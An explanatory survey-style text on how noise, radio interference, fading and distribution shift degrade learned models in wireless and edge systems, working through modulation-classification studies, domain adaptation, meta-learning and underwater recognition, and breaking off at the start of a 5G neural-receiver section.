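# Robustness of AI systems to unexpected inputs and wireless interference in edge and cyber-physical deployments

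## How noise, interference and unfamiliar conditions reach a trained model

Robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct output when its inputs are noisier or less complete than the examples it learned from, or differ from them in other ways. It matters most in systems that interact with the physical world. Learned models now decode radio signals, detect people from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi, find cars and pedestrians in radar and camera data, and warn when someone jams a satellite navigation receiver. Many of them run on edge devices, which are computers near the sensor or the user, such as phones, base stations, cameras and microcontrollers. These devices have limited power, memory and time to compute. Many models are also part of cyber-physical systems, such as cars, drones and factory lines, in which software senses and acts on physical things.

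A conventional radio receiver is designed around explicit statistical assumptions about the signal and the noise, and an engineer can check whether they hold. A learned model gets its assumptions from its training data, where they are not stated. Ye, Li and Juang (2026), in *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications*, observe that such models often remain tied to the environments that produced their data and may perform worse elsewhere. They may also fail silently, producing wrong output that looks normal in form and confidence.

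### From the scene to the model

Suppose a camera on a warehouse vehicle sends images by radio to a computer in the same building, where a model detects people so that the vehicle can brake. Problems can arise at every stage.

The scene itself can differ from the training data. If the training pictures show people walking upright under bright lamps, someone crouching in fog is unfamiliar, even when all the equipment works. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The camera's sensor also adds random variation to each pixel, which matters more in dim light because the signal is weaker. Glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, where differences in brightness are lost.

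The vehicle then compresses the picture, splits it into packets and transmits them. Engineers call everything that happens to the radio signal between transmitter and receiver the channel. The signal weakens and mixes with its own echoes. Other transmitters may add interference, and the receiver's circuits add noise. An error-correcting code repairs moderate damage. If the damage is too severe to repair, the receiver detects the bad packet with a checksum and discards it. This packet loss turns a gradual disturbance into an abrupt one. The picture arrives intact until signal quality falls below some threshold, and then pieces go missing or arrive too late to use for braking.

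Preprocessing can hide the fact that data was lost. Many video decoders fill a missing block with the same block from the previous frame. The result looks like an ordinary picture, but a person who just stepped into that block isn't in it.

Neural receivers and Wi-Fi sensing models take in measurements of the radio wave before any error correction, so noise and echoes reach them directly. Preprocessing can also make the effect worse. If the software divides each block of samples by the largest one, a burst with ten times the amplitude of the wanted signal shrinks that signal to a tenth of its usual size throughout the block, even when the burst is absent.

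### Measuring noise, interference and fading

Thermal noise comes from the random motion of electrons, so a receiver has it even when no other transmitter is on the air. Its power is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the bandwidth, or kTB (*Receiver thermal noise*, from CEPT, the body in which European telecommunications administrations cooperate). The receiver's electronics add more noise, which engineers express as a "noise figure". CEPT's *Receiver noise floor* (2026) gives the example of a receiver with a bandwidth of 5 MHz and a noise figure of 9 decibels, which has a noise floor of −98 dBm. That is 98 decibels below one milliwatt, or about 0.16 trillionths of a watt.

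A decibel (dB) expresses a ratio of powers: ten times its base-10 logarithm. Ten decibels mean a factor of 10 and twenty a factor of 100. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power. The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) adds the power of unwanted transmissions to the denominator:

SNR = S / N  SINR = S / (N + I)

If a signal has power 100 and the noise has power 1, the SNR is 100, or 20 dB. If another transmitter in the same band adds interference of power 10, the SINR is 100 / 11, about 9.1, or 9.6 dB. The interferer is ten times weaker than the wanted signal, but it lowers the ratio by more than 10 dB because it is ten times stronger than the noise. On CEPT's example receiver, these powers would correspond to a signal at −78 dBm and an interferer at −88 dBm.

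In 5G, the phone measures SINR on reference signals whose content is known in advance. ETSI's *TS 138 215 V17.4.0* (2024) defines SINR as the average power of those signals divided by the average power of noise and interference, both in watts. This ratio does not show how interference varies over time. A signal of power 100, received with noise of power 1 and steady interference of power 10, has an SINR of 9.6 dB. If the interferer instead transmits at power 100 for a tenth of the time, the average interference and the SINR stay the same, but the ratio falls to about 0 dB during each burst and returns to 20 dB between bursts. Training on steady noise at 9.6 dB does not expose a model to these swings.

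Fading changes the numerator, the received signal power. The textbook chapter *The wireless channel* divides fading into two types. Large-scale fading comes from distance and from obstacles such as hills and buildings, and a fade behind an obstacle lasts seconds or minutes. Small-scale fading comes from reflected waves, which reinforce the direct wave if they arrive in step with it and cancel it if they arrive half a cycle apart.

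The chapter works this out for a single reflecting wall. A receiver moving along the line between transmitter and wall passes from a peak of signal strength to a valley within a quarter of a wavelength. At 900 MHz the wavelength is 33 centimetres, so a quarter is about 8 centimetres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 5 milliseconds. The pattern also depends on frequency. If the echo travels 300 metres further than the direct wave, it arrives a microsecond late, and changing the frequency by 500 kHz can turn a peak into a valley. A signal that spans a wide range of frequencies can therefore lose some of them and keep others. Receivers track this with channel state information (CSI), an estimate of how the channel changed the amplitude and phase at each frequency.

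### Information loss and model mismatch

All of these disturbances can lower a model's accuracy, through either information loss or model mismatch, and the remedy for one does not work on the other. Information loss removes the evidence needed for the answer, so no model could recover it. In model mismatch, the input still contains the answer, but the model makes errors because it was fitted to different conditions.

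An example with made-up figures shows the difference. A sensor returns a number centred on −1 when a parking space is empty and +1 when it is occupied. Both states are equally likely. Gaussian noise (random error with a bell-shaped distribution) shifts each reading, and a classifier reports "occupied" whenever the reading is above 0.

With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a reading must shift by two standard deviations to cross the threshold, which happens 2.3% of the time. With noise of standard deviation 1.0, a shift of one standard deviation is enough, and the error rate rises to 15.9%. Changing the threshold or using a larger network would not reduce this rate, because the two groups of readings overlap heavily and a reading of 0.3 can easily come from either.

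With the noise back at 0.5, a warming sensor that reads 0.8 too high shifts the average reading to −0.2 for empty spaces and +1.8 for occupied ones. The classifier then calls an empty space occupied 34.5% of the time and almost never misses an occupied one. Its average error is about 17%, slightly worse than when the noise was doubled, but moving the threshold to 0.8 brings the error back to 2.3%.

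| Condition (constructed) | Error, threshold at 0 | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Noise 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Noise 0.5, offset +0.8 | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Noise 1.0, offset +0.8 | 22.8% | 15.9% |

In the last row, both causes act together. The error is roughly 20 percentage points above its original level. A better threshold removes about 7 of those points, but no threshold can remove the other 14.

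Statisticians call the quantity in the right-hand column the Bayes error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes it as the error that remains however one trains the classifier. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved for two-class problems that degrading a signal never lowers its Bayes error. The error stays the same only if no degraded signal could have come from either of two originals that favour different classes. A degradation can therefore destroy a great deal of detail without harming classification, provided it never makes the two classes look alike.

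*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) points out that an invertible change to the inputs leaves the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate, unchanged, because one can undo the change and then apply the old best classifier. Here, subtracting 0.8 from each reading undoes the shift. The guarantee no longer applies if the change can't be inverted. If the sensor reports every value above 0.5 as 0.5, some shifted readings on both sides of the best threshold, 0.8, become the same number, and this loss of information raises the Bayes error from 2.3% to about 4.3%. A limit of 1 would not raise it, because every reading above 1 is classified as "occupied" with or without the limit.

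Cleaning up a degraded signal cannot lower its Bayes error, because it adds no information. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend training a classifier directly on degraded examples when engineers know how the degradation works. When engineers don't know this, a restoration step can still help a fixed classifier by making its inputs more like its training data. Reducing the loss of information requires more evidence, such as a second sensor, another antenna or a repeated transmission. In the parking example, the average of four readings with independent noise of 1.0 behaves like one reading with noise of 0.5, and the error falls from 15.9% to 2.3%.

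Engineers cannot determine the Bayes error directly outside constructed examples, but they can retrain a model on the disturbed conditions and measure how much of the performance drop it recovers. The recovered part was due to mismatch between training and deployment conditions. The rest is an upper bound on the loss due to missing information, because a better model or more data might recover some of it.

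A change in the noise level and a change in the offset are both distribution shifts, because each makes the data differ from the training set. In radio, the shift often comes from a change in surroundings. *Generalizable Learning for Massive MIMO CSI Feedback in Unseen Environments* (2025) examines a system in which a phone compresses its channel estimate with one neural network and a base station with many antennas reconstructs it with another. The estimates depend on the surroundings, and performance drops severely in new ones. For lossless compression, which is simpler, the effect of a mismatch can be stated exactly. As *Mismatch in the Classification of Linear Subspaces* (2015) notes, a lossless code designed for the wrong distribution uses extra bits, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed distribution is from the true one, determines how many.

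### Chance, accident and intent

The source of a disturbance matters as well as its strength. Random noise is unrelated to the signal or the model, and repeated measurements average it out. Interference is someone's transmission, so it has its own structure and may closely resemble the wanted signal. *Radio Interference*, from the ITU (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), explains that the Radio Regulations define interference by its effect, as unwanted energy that degrades reception or causes a receiver to misinterpret or lose information it could otherwise have extracted. The cause may be accidental or intentional. According to the ITU, designers have for decades handled accidental interference well with a margin, a reserve of extra signal power.

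Jamming is deliberate interference meant to prevent reception. The regulations forbid it, along with false or misleading signals. A margin protects less well against jamming, because the jammer can raise the power or target the moments and frequencies where interference does the most damage. An ordinary jammer doesn't need to know anything about the model behind the receiver, because it works by overpowering the signal, and so mostly through information loss.

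To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker uses the model, or a copy of it, to search for the small change to the input that does the most damage. Ding and colleagues define "robust error" as the average loss when, for every input, the attacker picks the worst change within a fixed size limit. In the parking example with noise of 0.5, an attacker who can move each reading by up to 0.3 and always pushes it towards the threshold raises the error from 2.3% to 8.1%. A push of the same size in a random direction raises it to 4.3%.

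The gap is modest when each input is a single number but can be enormous when it contains many, as an example from Ding and colleagues shows. Each input consists of d numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker may change each number by up to ε. If the class depends only on whether the first number exceeds one half, the robust error is 2ε. If it depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds d/2, the robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For a thousand numbers and ε = 0.05, the robust error is 10% in the first case and at least 90% in the second, although both tasks have a Bayes error of zero. Small changes in the same direction add up over a thousand numbers, while random ones largely cancel, so good results under random noise are not evidence of safety against an attacker.

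Robustness against an attacker also doesn't carry over easily from one setting to another. When Ding and colleagues altered the brightness curve of a standard image dataset and retrained on the altered images, accuracy under attack changed with the curve. They infer that the lighting in images may affect how well a model can be defended on them.

### What edge devices cannot afford

In a data centre, engineers can address many of these problems with more computation, for example by running ten models and comparing their answers or by using a larger network trained on far more conditions. Edge devices seldom have the time or energy for this. *LQA* (2026), a paper on compressed vision-language models, estimates that a mid-sized image model at full numerical precision needs about 350 milliseconds and 2.7 joules per picture on a recent phone chip. A camera that delivers ten pictures a second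 leaves 100 milliseconds for each. Running ten such models one after another would take 3.5 seconds and 27 joules per picture, which would drain a 15 watt-hour battery after 2,000 pictures.

The same budget limits test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. In principle, the method suits model mismatch well because it amounts to moving the threshold during use. Many versions compute gradients, which training uses to decide how to change each parameter. *Tempora* (2026) found that these versions take about 2.7 to 6.1 times as long as inference on an ordinary processor, and roughly one to three times as long on a graphics processor. The best method changed with the hardware, so a ranking from a laboratory machine may not hold on the device.

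Some methods need less computation. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) describes one that avoids gradients and takes 0.042 seconds per image, while an older method in the same comparison takes about one second. In the paper's edge test, adaptation added 87 milliseconds to the 652 milliseconds that the model's main network already needed. The method used 696 megabytes of memory, the least in the comparison. That fits on a phone, but *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on dependable machine learning, notes that embedded systems also include microcontrollers with kilobytes of memory.

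A radio channel that swings from peak to valley in 5 milliseconds changes many times before an 87-millisecond adjustment is complete, so adaptation can come too late. Ye and colleagues note that adaptation also uses up the resource it is supposed to save, because it needs extra measurements and feedback over the air, and they warn against overreacting to short-lived fluctuations. Moving part of the computation to a nearby server reduces the load on the device but makes the result depend on the radio link, which may itself be failing. The smallest devices are left mostly with what engineers can prepare in advance, such as training on varied conditions, along with a run-time check that needs little computation and a fallback, a simpler or safer method that takes over when the learned model is not trusted.

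### Judging a robustness result

The eight cases range from a radio signal classifier to a fleet of robotaxis. Four questions apply to each: what was disturbed, how far performance fell and against which baseline, how the engineers responded, and whether the test was done in simulation or with real signals and machines.

It is hard to tell why a model performs worse in unfamiliar conditions, because several things often change at once. *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large models pretrained on radio data, criticizes evaluations because they tend to report one aggregate score for such conditions. It recommends separating the effects of changes in dataset, signal conditions and task from one another and from the effect of the adaptation method. The model's results should also be compared with those of a conventional algorithm under the same disturbance. If the model drops from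 98% to 80% while the conventional algorithm still reaches 95%, the evidence was still in the signal and the model failed to use it. That conclusion doesn't follow if the conventional algorithm has fallen to 50%.

A common remedy is to vary the simulated conditions during training. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) describes how designers draw echo delays, speed of motion and hardware faults at random for each batch of examples. This helps to the extent that real conditions fall within the range the designers thought of, so the review calls for measurements with real radio transmissions before anyone counts a system as robust.

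*A 3GPP-Compliant Benchmark Dataset for RIS-Aided Beyond 5G Networks* (2026) supports this for networks that use controllable reflecting surfaces. Its tests include sudden spikes of noise, noise in which each value depends on the one before, and a move from simulated to real data. Every model performed worse under each shift, and the move to real data reduced performance the most.

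## A classifier that identifies radio modulation

Modulation is the way a radio transmitter varies a steady wave, the carrier, to send information. Amplitude modulation (AM) varies the wave's strength, and frequency modulation (FM) varies its frequency. Digital schemes switch the carrier between a fixed set of states, or symbols. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two phases half a cycle apart, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits per symbol, and 8PSK uses eight to carry three. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies both amplitude and phase. A 16QAM symbol carries four bits and a 64QAM symbol carries six, but at equal power the 64 states are closer together, so a receiver is more likely to mistake one for another when there is noise.

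A phone's network specifies the modulation, but a receiver monitoring unfamiliar transmitters has to infer it from the signal. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, give the example of dynamic spectrum access, in which radios share frequencies and must determine whether a nearby transmitter is a broadcaster, a data link or a radar. Military listeners and regulators looking for unauthorized transmitters face the same task.

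### From samples to a label

The receiver shifts the signal down from its carrier frequency and records two numbers at each instant, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. Together they give the signal's amplitude and phase, and can be plotted as a point on a plane. A clean QPSK signal, sampled at the right instants, forms four tight clusters. In practice, noise spreads the clusters and echoes mix neighbouring symbols. Any mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators makes the whole pattern rotate.

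O'Shea and colleagues gave a neural network the raw samples in frames of 128 pairs. With about eight samples per symbol, a frame holds 8 to 16 symbols and lasts roughly an eighth of a millisecond at a million samples a second. The network's convolutional layers slide short filters along the frame, and each filter produces a large output wherever the signal resembles the filter's shape. Conventional receivers do something similar with a "matched filter", but an engineer derives its shape from the known symbol, whereas the network learns its filter shapes in training. Further layers combine the filter outputs into one score per modulation type, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network has to pick a type from its list, even for a kind of signal that was absent from its training data.

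At low SNR, the best network needed 2.5 to 5 dB less signal to match the accuracy of classifiers built on hand-designed statistics. Above 5 dB SNR, the two approaches performed about equally well.

### RadioML 2016.10a

Much of the later work on this task uses one dataset, RadioML 2016.10a. O'Shea and West generated it entirely in software, as they describe in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (2016). The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bits are equally likely, and the analog signals carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*. O'Shea and West used a simulated channel to add clock drift, carrier drift, fading and white noise. They then scaled each frame to the same energy to remove features that come only from the simulation. The dataset covers 11 modulation types, eight digital and three analog, at 20 SNR levels from −20 to +18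 dB, with 1,000 frames for each combination and 220,000 in all.

The digital signals all have the same nominal symbol rate, so a network trained on them learns little about other rates. Some labels are also impossible to recover from the signal. O'Shea and colleagues noted that in their own, closely related data, FM and one form of AM both reduce to a bare carrier when the podcast speaker pauses. They also noted that an 8PSK frame may happen to use only the phases of QPSK. With random data, that occurs in fewer than 1% of eight-symbol frames, so it can't explain much confusion between the two.

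The survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) found that most research used this dataset, and criticized some datasets for simulating signals and channels that researchers could have recorded. A successor, RML22, has "more realistic and carefully designed" signal parameters, according to *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor* (2024). DeepSig, which hosts the old datasets, now offers them for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers build new ones from real data. The dataset is still in use, however, and *HFEMCNet* (2026) includes it as one of three benchmarks. It can show which of two methods does better in the same simulation, but results on it are weak evidence of how a receiver would perform in the field.

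### Why one average misleads

O'Shea and colleagues report an accuracy of about 87.4% across all SNR levels and add that understanding this figure requires breaking it down by SNR. The figure is hard to reconcile with their results at −6 dB, where the classifiers they compared scored around 50%, give or take 20 points, since about a third of their test range lies below that level. *Robust and Fast Automatic Modulation Classification with CNN under Multipath Fading Channels* (2019) reports 90.7% on RadioML 2016.10a, but this is a maximum, not an average.

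*Deep Meets Classical* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for weak and strong signals. It compares a small neural network that uses raw samples, classifiers that use classical signal statistics (the best was a support vector machine), and FuseAMC, which combines the two approaches.

| Model | All levels | 0 dB and below | 6 dB and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on raw samples | 52.7% | 33.6% | 76.2% |
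| Best classical model | 50.7% | 24.1% | 84.3% |
| Fusion | 55.9% | 33.7% | 83.5% |

The network beats the classical model by two points on the overall average, but this ranking depends on the mixture of SNRs in the dataset, which its designers chose for convenience. Because 11 of the 20 test levels are at 0 dB or below, more than half of that average comes from signals no stronger than the noise. If a receiver instead got 90% of its signals at 6 dB or above and the rest at 0 dB or below, the classical model would score 78.3% and the network 71.9%, based on the accuracies in the table.

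Below about −10 dB, every method's accuracy falls to nearly one in eleven, the rate of random guessing. Signals at those levels make up a quarter of the test, so a classifier that made no mistakes on the rest would still average only about 77%. Yin and colleagues conclude that no method can recover the signal there. This is information loss, at least for frames of 128 samples, since a longer recording would contain more evidence.

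The models' confidence scores have the same problem. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The network's calibration error was only 1.6% across all signal levels, but 6.6% for weak signals and 7.3% for strong ones, because overconfidence in one range cancelled underconfidence in the other. An engineer who relied on the overall figure would set the wrong threshold for trusting the model in both ranges.

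### Fusing a network with classical statistics

The classical models work mainly from cumulants, which are averages of powers of the samples, arranged so that Gaussian noise adds nothing to them in the long run. For a signal x with zero mean, one of them is

C42 = mean(|x|⁴) − |mean(x²)|² − 2 · mean(|x|²)²

For ideal symbols of unit power, the cumulant C42 is −2 for BPSK, −1 for both QPSK and 8PSK, −0.68 for 16QAM and −0.62 for 64QAM. A related cumulant that uses x⁴ separates QPSK from 8PSK. The two QAM values differ by only 0.06, which is too little to measure reliably from 8 to 16 symbols. The classifier still confused these two types even at +18 dB.

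The method fails in noise because the model divides each cumulant by a power of the total received energy, which includes the noise. At 0 dB, half the received power is noise and C42 shrinks to a quarter of its clean value. At −10 dB, less than 1% of that value is left, and the random error of the estimate is much larger than what remains. The network's filters tolerate more noise than this method does.

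Yin and colleagues therefore combined the two. The network has about 198,000 parameters. Its partner is a set of boosted decision trees, which turn 16 statistics into a probability for each of the 11 types. A logistic regression takes the 22 probabilities z from both models and computes

p = softmax(Wz + b)

where softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities. The authors fitted the weights W and offsets b on frames that neither model had trained on. The whole system takes up about 5 megabytes and runs on one ordinary processor core. On the clean test set the network scored 0.527, the trees 0.496 and the fusion 0.559.

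Most of the gain comes from using both models, because averaging their probabilities already gave 0.556. Choosing one model according to the true SNR did worse, at 0.551, because it discards the other model's contribution.

The size of the classical approach's lead on strong signals is less certain, and O'Shea and colleagues had found no such lead. The comparison used classical models tuned with a search over settings, but an untuned network. Training also used only 100 frames per combination of type and SNR, a tenth of what the dataset offers.

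The trained models then classified the same 44,000 test frames with disturbances that were not in the training data. The accuracies are averages over all SNR levels and five training runs.

| Disturbance at test time | Network | Trees | Fusion | Change in fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.496 | 0.559 | |
| Sample rate 1% too high | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.482 | −0.077 |
| Two-path fading, echo at 0.3 of the amplitude | 0.409 | 0.469 | 0.470 | −0.089 |
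| Added noise, 6 dB below the signal | 0.448 | 0.398 | 0.464 | −0.095 |
| Added noise, 3 dB below the signal | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.361 | −0.197 |
| Carrier offset, 0.005 per sample | 0.364 | 0.312 | 0.351 | −0.208 |
| Carrier offset, 0.01 per sample | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.321 | −0.238 |

The fused classifier's score drops along with its components' scores in every row of the table. Yin and colleagues state that fusion does not correct for the shift. With the smaller carrier offset, the fused classifier even scores lower than the network alone.

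Some of the drop under extra noise comes from lost information, but a carrier offset destroys almost none. It rotates the samples at a steady rate, so a receiver that estimated the rate could rotate them back. If the offset is measured in cycles, 0.005 per sample rotates the pattern by 0.64 of a turn over one frame. The fourth power of the signal rotates four times as fast, about two and a half turns, so its average over the frame mostly cancels, which largely removes the feature that separates QPSK from 8PSK. The worst drops in the table therefore come mostly from model mismatch, and ordinary frequency correction before the classifier might undo much of the damage, though the study did not try this.

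In the fading row, the echo lowered the network's score by 0.118 and the trees' score by only 0.027, yet the fusion did no better than the trees alone. Plain averaging reached 0.505 on the same frames. The regression scored 0.002 higher than plain averaging on clean data but 0.035 lower under fading. Its weights were fitted on undisturbed data and gave the network too much influence once the channel changed. All of these disturbances were simulated and applied to synthetic signals.

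### Hiding the channel from the classifier

Another approach is to adapt the model using data from the new channel. Labels are scarce because someone would have to determine which modulation each unknown transmitter used, but unlabelled recordings are easy to collect. Domain-adversarial training uses these recordings to learn features that indicate the modulation but not the channel.

Shahriar (2025), in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Adaptation for Automatic Modulation Classification under Channel Variability*, applied it to two kinds of fading. In Rayleigh fading the receiver gets only scattered copies of the signal, with no dominant path. In Rician fading it also gets one strong, usually direct, wave. One kind serves as the source, for which labels exist, and the other as the target. Each round of training goes as follows:

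1. A feature extractor turns every example, from source and target alike, into a short list of numbers.
2. A label predictor guesses the modulation from those numbers. Its loss, L_y, counts source examples only, because the target examples have no labels.
3. A domain classifier guesses from the same numbers which channel the example came through. Its loss, L_d, counts both.
4. The domain classifier's parameters change so as to reduce L_d.
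5. On the way back to the feature extractor, the gradient of L_d has its sign reversed. The extractor's parameters therefore change so as to reduce L_y and increase L_d.

Written as one formula, the objective is

E = L_y(source) − λ · [L_d(source) + L_d(target)]

where each loss is an average over its examples. Training minimizes E over the extractor and the label predictor, and maximizes it over the domain classifier. The weight λ sets how much hiding the channel counts against classifying correctly. Shahriar raised it gradually from 0 to 1, so that useful features could form first.

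The justification is a bound from learning theory, under which the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus a measure of how far the features of the two domains differ, plus the error of the best single classifier for both. The method is designed to reduce the first two terms but guarantees nothing about the third. Nothing in the loss prevents the extractor from aligning the target's 16QAM features with the source's 64QAM features. The two channels would then look alike, but the classifier would mislabel those signals.

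Shahriar's simulated data cover five modulation types at five sampling frequencies, with each example reduced in advance to 202 computed features, so this network never handled raw samples. The accuracies by type at 100 MHz were:

| Modulation | Rayleigh to Rician: before | after | Rician to Rayleigh: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 84.38% | 88.24% | 55.01% | 69.94% |
| QPSK | 92.49% | 88.84% | 99.41% | 96.85% |
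| 16QAM | 58.05% | 47.71% | 95.17% | 95.17% |
| 64QAM | 88.91% | 89.49% | 64.62% | 60.19% |
| 256QAM | 100.00% | 100.00% | 87.77% | 90.14% |

"Before" is a smaller network trained on the source alone, so network size may explain part of any difference. BPSK accuracy rose nearly 15 points in one direction, and 16QAM accuracy fell more than 10 in the other. For Rayleigh to Rician, the paper reports that average accuracy rose from 85.57% to 88.08%, but the plain mean of the five types above falls from 84.8% to 82.9%, so the improvement is doubtful. For Rician to Rayleigh, both ways of averaging give a gain of about two points.

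There is little evidence that adaptation removed channel information from the features. After adaptation at 100 MHz, the domain classifier still identified the correct channel about 75% of the time, slightly more often than before. At 500 MHz and 1 GHz, it was correct every time. At those two frequencies, adaptation from Rayleigh to Rician lowered modulation accuracy from 29.90% and 41.26%, respectively, to 20%, which is chance for five modulation types.

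The method trained on half of the examples from the new channel, without labels. But Shahriar used accuracy on that channel to decide when to stop training, and measuring accuracy requires labels. A receiver in the field would need another rule for stopping and another way to notice that adaptation was doing harm.

### Training a model to adapt from a few examples

Meta-learning prepares the model before deployment so that a handful of labelled examples is enough later. The best-known version, MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), rehearses adaptation on many small tasks. For each task it starts from the shared parameters θ and takes a trial step on some of the task's examples:

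θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_support(θ)

It then measures the loss of θ′ on the task's other examples and changes θ to reduce that loss, summed over the tasks:

θ ← θ − β · ∇ Σ L_query(θ′)

Here ∇ is the gradient, and α and β are step sizes. The result is a starting point from which one or a few steps produce a large improvement.

In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) used adversarial attacks as the tasks. They combined five attack methods with 11 network designs, which stood in for the model that an attacker would copy. They used 50 of the 55 combinations for training and five for the final test. The training data came from RadioML 2016.10a and the test data from the later RadioML 2018.01A, which DeepSig describes as a mix of simulated channels and over-the-air recordings. The test covered the seven modulation types found in both datasets. After deployment, the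 model either continued ordinary training on a few labelled frames ("fine-tuning") or combined those frames with unlabelled ones in domain-adversarial training ("adaptation"). The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Training before deployment | No target data | 5 labels per type: fine-tuning | 5: adaptation | 10: fine-tuning | 10: adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
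| Clean signals | 79.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Clean and attacked signals | 66.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning on attacks | 53.6% | 50.5% | 46.5% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

A network trained only on clean 2016 signals did barely better on attacked 2018 signals than random guessing, which gives an error of 85.7% with seven modulation types. Meta-learning lowered the error by 26 points before the model had received any target data, and adaptation with ten labelled frames per type lowered it by another 14.5 points. The adapted model still misclassified about two in five signals. Every test included an attack, so the figures don't separate resistance to attacks from resistance to the new channel, and some of the 26-point reduction may have little to do with the channel.

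The saving in labels is easier to interpret. To reach roughly the same accuracy, a model trained on clean signals needed 57 labelled frames per type with fine-tuning and 26 with adaptation. The meta-learned model needed eight with fine-tuning and five with adaptation, and its adaptation took 0.46 seconds. These counts exclude the unlabelled target frames that adaptation also uses. Owfi and colleagues expect the labels to come from pilots, which are known reference signals. A cooperating transmitter that can send pilots could also send its modulation type directly. For an unknown transmitter, even five correct labels per type may be hard to get.

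### From simulation to the sea

Underwater communication relies on sound because radio waves fade quickly in seawater. In *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, Qian, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated signals and used recordings from the sea only for testing. The 2,100 recordings came from two trials in the South China Sea, 700 from March 2025 and 1,400 from November. The seven classes are five communication schemes, a steady tone and a frequency sweep.

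The SCP-TriCA model uses three representations of each one-second recording: a map of energy over time and frequency, a map of patterns that repeat in step with the symbols, and the spectra of the signal's second and fourth powers. Squaring a BPSK signal cancels its half-cycle phase jumps and leaves a sharp line at twice the carrier frequency. A QPSK signal must be raised to the fourth power to produce a sharp line, so the two spectra help tell these types apart.

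The model merges the two maps first. It then computes a version a that rests on the maps alone and a version b that also draws on the power spectra, and blends them:

h = (1 − g) · a + g · b

The gate g is a set of values between 0 and 1 that the model computes separately for each recording. FuseAMC's weights, by contrast, stayed fixed when the channel changed. All the models in the table were trained on the same data, and the last three are earlier designs by other groups.

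| Model | Simulation, same conditions as training | Simulation, SNR below training range | Sea, March | Sea, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-TriCA | 95.33% | 65.48% | 91.14% | 94.86% |
| SCP-TriCA without the gate | 94.84% | 63.62% | 90.86% | 78.14% |
| IQFormer | 93.96% | 60.26% | 71.00% | 63.79% |
| S&SEFM | 85.71% | 56.34% | 75.43% | 65.50% |
| TSTR | 79.17% | 53.97% | 60.71% | 71.86% |

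IQFormer was within 1.4 points of the new model in matched simulation but 20 and 31 points behind it at sea. Removing the gate lowered the score by half a point in simulation and by almost 17 points on the November recordings. A team with only simulated data would have had little reason to prefer the model that did better at sea. The repeating-pattern map, used alone, was the most robust of the three representations in simulation at low SNR but the worst at sea.

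The researchers also passed the same signal types through two publicly available underwater channels from Norwegian waters. SCP-TriCA scored 94.14% on the calmer channel and 90.34% on the one that varied faster, where IQFormer dropped to 70.34%. These scores make it less likely that the earlier result depends on how the researchers built their own benchmark.

The model needed no recordings from the trials, but half of its simulated examples contained noise measured at sea, and two of the three simulated locations lie close to the trial areas. The model also receives each signal's carrier frequency and bandwidth, which a listener would normally have to estimate first. A one-second BPSK recording in this benchmark also holds 40 to 1,000 symbols, far more than a RadioML frame. Noise still limits the model, as the 65% result below the training range shows. The transmitter and receiver stood still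 in the simulations, so the training data included none of the frequency shifts that a moving ship would cause.

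## A neural receiver for 5G uplink signals

A 5G base station has to recover every bit that a phone sends on the uplink, the direction from phone to base station. A modulation classifier only identifies the type of signal, which the base station already knows. Conventional methods already recover the bits well, so a neural network has to outperform them, and they remain available as a fallback.

### How a conventional receiver recovers the bits

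5G uses orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which splits the band into many narrow subcarriers and sends a separate stream of symbols on each. Elnashar, an executive at the telecom operator e&, simulated such a link in Elnashar (2026), in *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, with 312 subcarriers. Transmission proceeds in slots of one millisecond, and each slot is 14 symbols long. A slot is therefore a grid of 312 by 14 cells. Most cells carry data, and some carry pilots, whose values the receiver knows in advance. In each cell the received value is y = h·x + w, where x is the transmitted symbol, h is the change of amplitude and phase in the channel, and w is noise. The receiver then works in four steps:

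1. Channel estimation. In a pilot cell the receiver knows x, so y / x gives an estimate of h. It interpolates between the pilots to estimate h in the data cells.
2. Equalisation. The receiver undoes h in each data cell. Plain division by h would amplify the noise wherever the signal has faded, so the usual method, minimum mean-square error (MMSE), computes h*·y / (|h|² + N). Here h* is h with its phase reversed and N is the noise power relative to the symbol's.
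3. Soft demapping. The receiver compares the result with the possible symbols, 16 of them for 16QAM, and works out how likely each of the symbol's bits is to be 1.
4. Decoding. An error-correcting code uses these likelihoods to repair wrong bits, and a checksum shows whether the repair worked.

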